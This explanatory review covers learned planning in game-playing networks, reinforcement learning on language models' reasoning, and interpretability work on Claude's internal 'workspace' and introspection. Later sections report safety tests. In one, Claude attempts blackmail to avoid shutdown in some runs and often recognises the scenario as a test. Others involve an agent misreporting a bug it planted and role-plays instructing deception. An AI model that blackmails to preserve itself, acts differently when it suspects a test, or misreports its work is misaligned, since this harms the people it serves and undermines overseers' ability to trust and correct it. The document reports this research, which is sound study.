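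Weaker weights connect the channels for different directions, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it and then turn. When channels for two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other. In one level that the researchers traced, a box had two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. Both appeared while the network was computing its first move. While it was computing its second, the "down" channel became dominant at the box's square, and the other route faded. When the researchers removed the weights behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

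The same weights can undo a mistake. In a larger level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative values that walls produce spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the junction. The other branch then became active and met the route coming from the box. To check this explanation, the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through that wall.

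Whether this counts as search depends on how the network chooses between routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the network compares plans by their expected reward. They found none, though they had low confidence in that result. The later work found that routes do compete, but the one with the stronger activations wins. This is usually the shorter route, because it connects the box to the target sooner. But when the researchers placed two partly built routes in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, the network completed both and took the longer one. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, scores every line of play by its expected result.

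### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network with tree search switched off. The network has no recurrence and chooses a move after a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead must happen across those layers.

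The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. As the network processed each position, they replaced the hidden state for a single square with the one from a slightly altered position. In the middle layers, this mattered far more at the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply than at most other squares. Replacing that square's hidden state reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though both varied greatly with the position.

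Leela's network is a less pure case of learned planning than the Sokoban agents. It learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run, so its training targets already reflected the benefits of looking ahead. It also cannot spend longer on a hard position unless the engine runs an external search.

A correct plan also doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the chess network Leela would play if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output did not. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and it solved 72% of them when the researchers weakened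 its preference for reducing the opponent's threats.

This is a chess version of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in language models. Leela's own search would have put 93% of the training target on the winning move, so the training method was not at fault. The network had apparently learned to favor safe moves, which is sensible in most games, and it did so even where its own look-ahead had found a better move.

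### What carries over to other puzzles

A trained Sokoban agent's weights do not change as it plays, so a plan it finds in one level does not make it better at the next. During training, the weights change in response to rewards from the game. Unlike AlphaZero, which learns to reproduce the results of its own searches, the agent is not trained to reproduce its finished plans. Better plans during training presumably help the agent solve more levels and so get more useful rewards, but these studies did not measure that effect.

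The agents can also solve puzzles somewhat different from those they trained on. The agents that Guez and colleagues trained on four boxes lost only 3.5% of their success rate with seven. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's last stage, which only fits a 10×10 board, with probes that can read a board of any size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed beyond that, however long it waited. The 2025 analysis attributes this failure to activations fading as a route gets longer. Making the relevant weights 20% stronger let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25, but much larger increases could leave it stuck on wrong routes.

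All of these tests were done in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, and early signs in an agent trained separately on a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

In all these experiments, people read and altered the hidden state. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI could do some of this work. They gave a team of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld the answers and web access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 76% of the original findings. The models may have seen the published paper in training, although other agent systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%. The team did best at finding what the hidden state represents. It was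 weaker at changing the network's plans, and it missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

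## How language models learn from their own written reasoning

A Sokoban agent can carry a half-finished plan in its hidden state from one tick to the next. Most language models have a narrower channel. They are transformers, networks in which each layer reads what the layer below computed for the current token and the earlier ones, so information moves only upwards through the layers. When a result first appears near the top, the lower layers can use it only if the model writes it down as a token and takes that token in again. (Some experimental models return the hidden state itself, without words.)

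Suppose a model has to add 487 and 215. If it answers immediately, it must compute the first digit in a single pass through its layers, even though that digit depends on two carries. If it writes out its work, it can start with 7 + 5 = 12, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over. The tens are then 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the middle digit is 0 and 1 carries over again. The hundreds are 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which gives 702. Each step is easy because the model can read the result of the previous one.

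Longer text also gives the network more steps of computation, as the work on factual recall found, so written reasoning might help regardless of its content. Researchers have to change the words to test whether the content matters.

### Whether the text does any work

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues edited a model's reasoning in various ways while the model was writing it. They used a small base model (one trained only to predict text) and a copy further trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They tested on 120 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition. As the base model wrote, they compared its preferred next token with the trained copy's at every step.

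| Change to the base model's text | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained copy's first choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| (The trained copy by itself) | 19.3% |

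The two models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, so the base model wrote nearly all of the text that scored 18.4%. The few tokens from the other model also nearly doubled the length of the responses, because each one changed what the base model wrote next.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a response can bring a base model's performance close to that of its trained copy. The trained copy usually begins with "Alright", which probably cues a kind of text that the base model already knows how to write. The paper also reports that almost any token can become such a cue if it replaces the existing one in the training data. The trained copy uses "Wait" nearly six times per response, often before checking a step. Forcing the word on the base model cut its score by more than half, presumably because pausing to check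 helps only when there is something to check.

A model's written reasoning can change its answer for better or worse, but not every sentence may contribute. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing words like "Wait" shortened the responses without making them less accurate. A model can also reach a correct answer after an unsound argument, which is a serious problem when researchers use the answer to decide which arguments to train on.

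### STaR and its hints

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), introduced a simple way to train a model on its own reasoning:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. Keep the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for the reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
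4. Train the original model on everything kept, and use the result to write the reasoning for the next round.

This method is related to the expert iteration behind AlphaZero, but uses a filter instead of tree search. A question that the model always gets wrong leaves nothing to train on after filtering, so without hints the loop stops once the model no longer solves anything new. Hints help because working backwards from the answer is easier. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. A model given the answer "grocery cart" only has to explain why groceries would be there before the customer pays.

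The researchers tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shown worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

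The scores are low by later standards, but 72.5% nearly matched the score of a model 30 times as large that had trained to answer directly. Hints made little difference on the word problems.

The loop also built on its own results. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits. Without hints, it generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next. Once it could add three-digit numbers well, it produced its first correct four-digit examples, which became training data. When the researchers later added longer sums, the model also solved many with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

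Reasoning passes the filter whenever its final answer is correct. A random guess on a five-choice question therefore passes a fifth of the time, and some of the reasoning that Zelikman and colleagues examined only mentioned the topic or asserted that the question implied the answer. When they made the model's choices more random to collect more correct answers, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsense and learning stalled. The method also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older model, could not start learning this way even on addition.

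### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and group-relative reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea on a far larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a base model with 671 billion weights and learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules scored them by comparing maths answers with the correct ones or running programs against test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right places, but no rule assessed the reasoning itself.

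STaR discards failed attempts. DeepSeek's method, group-relative policy optimization, also learns from them, by comparing attempts at the same question. Each attempt i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the other six less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in steps that did not help reach the answer.

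| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. STaR's hints were meant to solve this same problem.

Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the first, to supply a value estimate for a half-finished response. Here the group's average does that job. For each attempt, the training increases

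min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − βD

where ρ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so one update gains nothing by making it more than 20% likelier. D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

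The run lasted 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over the model's attempts. The model also scored 95.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and did better than about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing rewarded length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage its use of "wait" rose suddenly. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as something the model developed on its own, but people had some influence. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers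 written by OpenAI's models, so it had probably seen many examples of careful checking before reinforcement learning began.

Since the reward depended on results, the reasoning didn't have to be easy to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one argument. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

A model can also learn to build on a complete earlier solution. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) saved a model's attempts during training and turned them into new tasks, in which the model was rewarded for improving on the saved attempt. They favoured starting points whose results varied most, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. The models trained on one revision at a time, but in tests they kept improving their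 solutions over more successive revisions than was typical in training.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

All of this training depends on questions with known answers or programs that somebody can test. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) used ordinary web pages instead. Writers leave out most of the thinking behind what they write. The writer of one page in the study tells readers to centre their data before a principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. A language model inferred the missing reason, which is that without centring, the calculation would partly measure where the data lie rather than how they spread.

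The researchers cut each document into passages and inserted a thought for each. They then trained a single model to write the thought and then the passage, which taught it to use such thoughts. They also trained it to work out the thought from the passage, so that it could prepare its own training material.

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, first supplied the thoughts. A model with 1.1 billion weights scored 25.4% on the MATH benchmark after training on the text with these thoughts added, compared with 5.7% after training on the plain text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of it.

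In a second experiment, the small model received only a little help at the start and then inferred the thoughts itself. It generated several candidate thoughts for each passage, and the procedure favoured those that best explained the passage. The model's MATH score and text prediction improved over at least three rounds, and generating more candidates increased the gains.

The human text took the place of an answer key, because a useful thought makes the real next passage easier to predict. Inferring the thoughts, like decrypting a message, adds no facts but makes the existing ones easier to learn. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gains to better thoughts in each round. If that is right, this is a small case of a system getting better at improving itself, since each better model prepared better training material for the next. Three rounds with one small model are too few to show how far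 this could go.

### New ability or easier access

R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the chance of success rises by 58 points for a single attempt but by less than one point for 256 attempts. This is a large improvement for anyone who wants a single answer, but it is less promising for a system that is supposed to keep making discoveries and building on them, because such gains run out once the model reliably solves the problems it could already solve occasionally.

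In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with copies trained by reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained copies solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one maths benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy at a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

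Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 256 blind guesses would include the right number about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. At least one response was sound for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, and for 23 of 25 with the trained copy. Their check on AIME covered only about half a dozen problems per model and found somewhat more lucky answers. The programming results followed the same pattern and are more convincing, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

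The group-relative formula helps explain the loss. If the model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, so the problem usually contributes nothing, while updates on easier problems keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage in exactly these problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty because its opponent in self-play was always exactly as strong as it was.

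In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning improved results at every number of attempts. This bears on Gwern's question about where new information comes from. An answer key shows which of the model's own attempts to favour, but a stronger model's solution can contain a step that the model being trained would hardly ever have written.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

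One reply was that the training had been too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. Long runs tend to narrow a model's output until it stops exploring, so the researchers penalized drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but single-attempt gains, even large ones, can't settle the dispute.

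Such runs also levelled off. In *BroRL* (2025), a long run with 16 attempts per problem stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, and further training with the same setup raised its maths score only from 61.7 to 62.0. Switching to 512 attempts per problem restarted progress, even though the total number of attempts was similar. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts fail 72% of the time, while 512 attempts almost always include at least one success.

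Stronger evidence of new ability comes from tasks that are rare in base models' training data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used invented families of programming problems that the starting model failed even with many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The model must have received some reward before accuracy rose, because a group of attempts that all fail equally provides no training signal.

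*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a sensible way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pre-training had included little of the task and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary maths benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because base models were already trained on so much similar material.

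Models may also gain new abilities by combining old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The models learned to reuse such parts in puzzles with more numbers and in arrangements they had not practised, a kind of progress that pass@k doesn't reveal.

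In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that models need some prior exposure to combined steps before they can learn longer combinations. Its problems are chains in which each result feeds the next step. A model that had seen two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but one that knew only the individual steps did not improve at all. This conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Training on combined tasks from the start may be better, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that it also improved the separate skills.

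### The dispute in 2026

On familiar mathematics, most recent evidence still suggests that training mainly makes a model's existing abilities easier to access. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the model could solve all 29 even before training. The paper acknowledges that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by 2.1 points when it had one attempt at each problem, but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64.

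It would still be wrong to describe the training as nothing more than greater confidence in the answers that a model already prefers. Zhang and colleagues tested that directly, with a sampling method that strongly favours whatever the base model considers most probable. On MATH-500 this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain. The correct answers used in training supply something that the base model's own preferences lack, which is information about which of its many possible responses are right. (Some later methods try to do without them.)

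The same study suggests that the loss of breadth is partly avoidable. Here are its AIME results for the base model, the trained copy, and the mixture in which the trained copy supplied about 4% of the tokens:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained copy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

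At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained copy score about the same, as the 2025 work would predict, but the mixture beats the trained copy by 6 points. Its lead over the base model is about as large but less statistically certain. The trained copy had evidently learned choices that help on problems it could not solve on its own. The mixture is more useful as an experiment than as a product because it has to run both models at every step.

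Researchers have not settled the question (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026), and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) has extended it to models that act as agents. Many of the experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and much larger ones may behave differently. It does seem clear that rewards for correct answers can't teach a model anything if it never answers correctly.

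Training on a few solutions from a teacher can raise that limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability. They picked 20 problems near that limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a wider set. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by half a point.

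## What a language model can read of its own internal states

A model that writes out its reasoning can read its own words back, but much of its computation never appears in the text. When Anthropic's model Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8" without writing "spider", so it must have identified the animal internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) looked for such unwritten steps in several Claude models and found a small set of representations that hold them and that many later computations can use. The paper calls this set a workspace, after the neuroscientific theory that the brain's specialised systems share selected information through one common channel.

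The study gives unusually detailed evidence that a language model builds on intermediate results without writing them out. A separate and harder question is whether a model can also examine its own hidden states and know that it is doing so.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers began with a single criterion. They wanted representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, even if it was not about to do so. To find them, they measured how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model produces from that point on. For each layer ℓ they computed

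J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer hidden state for the same token or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in h_final,t′ changes in response to a small change in each number in h_ℓ,t. E is the average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

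The method works because it averages a nudge's effects over many passages. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" may mainly make the model more likely to write "8", while in other passages it would have other effects. These particular effects largely cancel out in the average, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

To read a hidden state h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

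Multiplying by J_ℓ translates the hidden state into the final layer's format, and norm rescales it. W is the matrix the model always uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of tokens.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the later layers swapped them. J_ℓ would turn (3, 1) into (1, 3). If the first number in the result is the score for "table" and the second is the score for "spider", the lens ranks "spider" first. An older method, the logit lens, doesn't apply J_ℓ and would rank "table" first. In Claude, the two methods agree in the last layers, but the logit lens often gives nonsense in earlier ones.

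The method also assigns each token a direction in the hidden state, which lets researchers remove one concept and insert another. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the readouts start to make sense about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, they show the model's next output word instead. In the layers between, about 25 of the token directions are typically active at one position, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

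### Report, control, reasoning and reuse

The lens picks out representations of things a model could say, so they were bound to have some connection with what it says. The researchers tested whether the model also uses these representations for other purposes.

To study how Claude reports its internal states, researchers asked it to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was at the top of the readout. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, Claude answered "rugby". They then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part that the lens directions could express and the remainder. The part they could express made up only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

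In the test of deliberate control, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the readout. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the copied sentence contained no arithmetic. Telling Claude to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling Claude to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it. People also have trouble keeping something out of mind when told not to think about it.

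Silent reasoning is the most important of these tests for a system meant to build on its own results. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, replacing the unwritten step changed the answer to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

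Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that later layers worked out the answer from the new animal. If the "ant" direction already contained some of "6", the swap might instead have inserted the new answer directly. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

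The researchers tested reuse by making the same swap while Claude answered different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials covering sixteen kinds of question, the swap produced the right new answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens does not capture how it represents them. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the readout before the swap.

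The network's wiring fits the idea of a shared channel. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to these directions as to ordinary ones. A small group of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, also copies them from one position to another. A concept that Claude has computed at one word without writing it can therefore still be available several words later.

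### What fails without the workspace

A language model does not need the workspace for most of what it does. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read various questions about the passage.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
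| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The results were much the same for eight passages. In every row, Claude clearly uses the fact that the text is Spanish, but it takes that fact from the workspace only in the first three tasks.

The contrast was even clearer for line lengths. When Claude continues a text with fixed-width lines, it tracks how many characters it has used so it can break the line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. So Claude can bring a fact it normally uses automatically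 into the workspace when a question requires it, though the study doesn't explain how.

The researchers then suppressed the workspace as a whole. At every token, they removed the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except those for words already among the model's ten most likely outputs. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage.

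On the GSM8K math word problems, suppressing the workspace hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so written steps can evidently replace part of what the workspace does.

The workspace is also small. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any one time, even counting every layer. Many more appeared when the words came from a single category, but largely because the readout filled with the whole category, including words Claude had not reached yet.

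Internal states that a model doesn't put into words can affect its actions as well as its answers. In one safety test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The readout of Claude's internal states contained "fake" and "fictional" early on, and Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the internal directions for such words, Claude described the situation as a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the great majority of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

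### Training what a model would say

If silent reasoning uses representations of things a model could say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons, even when nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Take about ten thousand tasks, let Haiku 4.5 start on each one, and stop it at a random turn.
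2. Add a question that asks it to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. Have the same model write a reflection on its situation, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) in front of it.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training did not reward good behaviour in the tasks themselves or show the model examples of it. In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect.

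The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to take over and write a progress report. Another model graded the reports from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test used 100 role-plays, each with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a law firm's fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

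After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before the model wrote anything. To test whether they mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words. On the progress reports, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The progress-report result is strong evidence that the training worked through the workspace. In the role-plays, some of the improvement from training must have come from elsewhere.

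This is an unusual way to improve a model with its own text. STaR trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer. Here, the text comes after the point where training is meant to change behaviour, and the model never writes it when in use. The gain lasts because it is in the weights. The method shows how to put something into the workspace, but it does not show how a model might discover something there, because the principles came from people and the model did not choose the situations or the questions.

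### Limits and the comparison with the brain

The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, or tell whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They don't know how to predict which tasks will need the workspace, what makes a representation enter it, or whether the early layers are really empty. They also warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace, as line-breaking does.

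The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) helped to develop the theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they compared the results with that theory and called the finding a landmark. They had discussed the study with the Anthropic team while it was in progress, and some of its experiments answer their questions, so their expert commentary is not entirely independent.

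One of these experiments concerned ignition, in which information in the brain seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about the depth where the workspace begins, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this promising, though they say ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated.

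Another experiment tested control over an automatic response. Claude read a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country the description implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but it made Claude wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different one.

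The differences from the brain matter more for self-improvement. The brain keeps a thought going by passing signals around in loops. Claude has no such loops, so it can keep a long thought going only by writing. It also has no lasting memory of its experiences, so whatever it works out in the workspace is lost when the conversation ends, unless somebody uses the results for training.

The study's evidence is about what information is available to Claude for which tasks, and that is enough to answer the question here. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

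### Using a state and inspecting it

In every neural network, later layers use what earlier layers computed. When Claude turns "spider" into "8", its later layers use a representation, but this doesn't require Claude to know that the representation exists. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this distinction to the one between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

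*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report about itself introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The model must not be able to infer the state from text it has already written. It must also register something about the state, such as that a thought is present, before it puts the state into words. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the last condition.

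To test models against these conditions, Lindsey recorded Claude's hidden state after the request "Tell me about" a word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

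Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concept vectors about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the injections did not simply make it more agreeable. Even when the model failed to report a concept, the concept could affect its answer. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

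Another experiment tested an ability that might be more useful to a model. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's hidden states from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why. Its response must have depended on traces of its earlier state, because the visible text was the same both times. The experiment also shows that somebody can easily fool such a check by altering those states.

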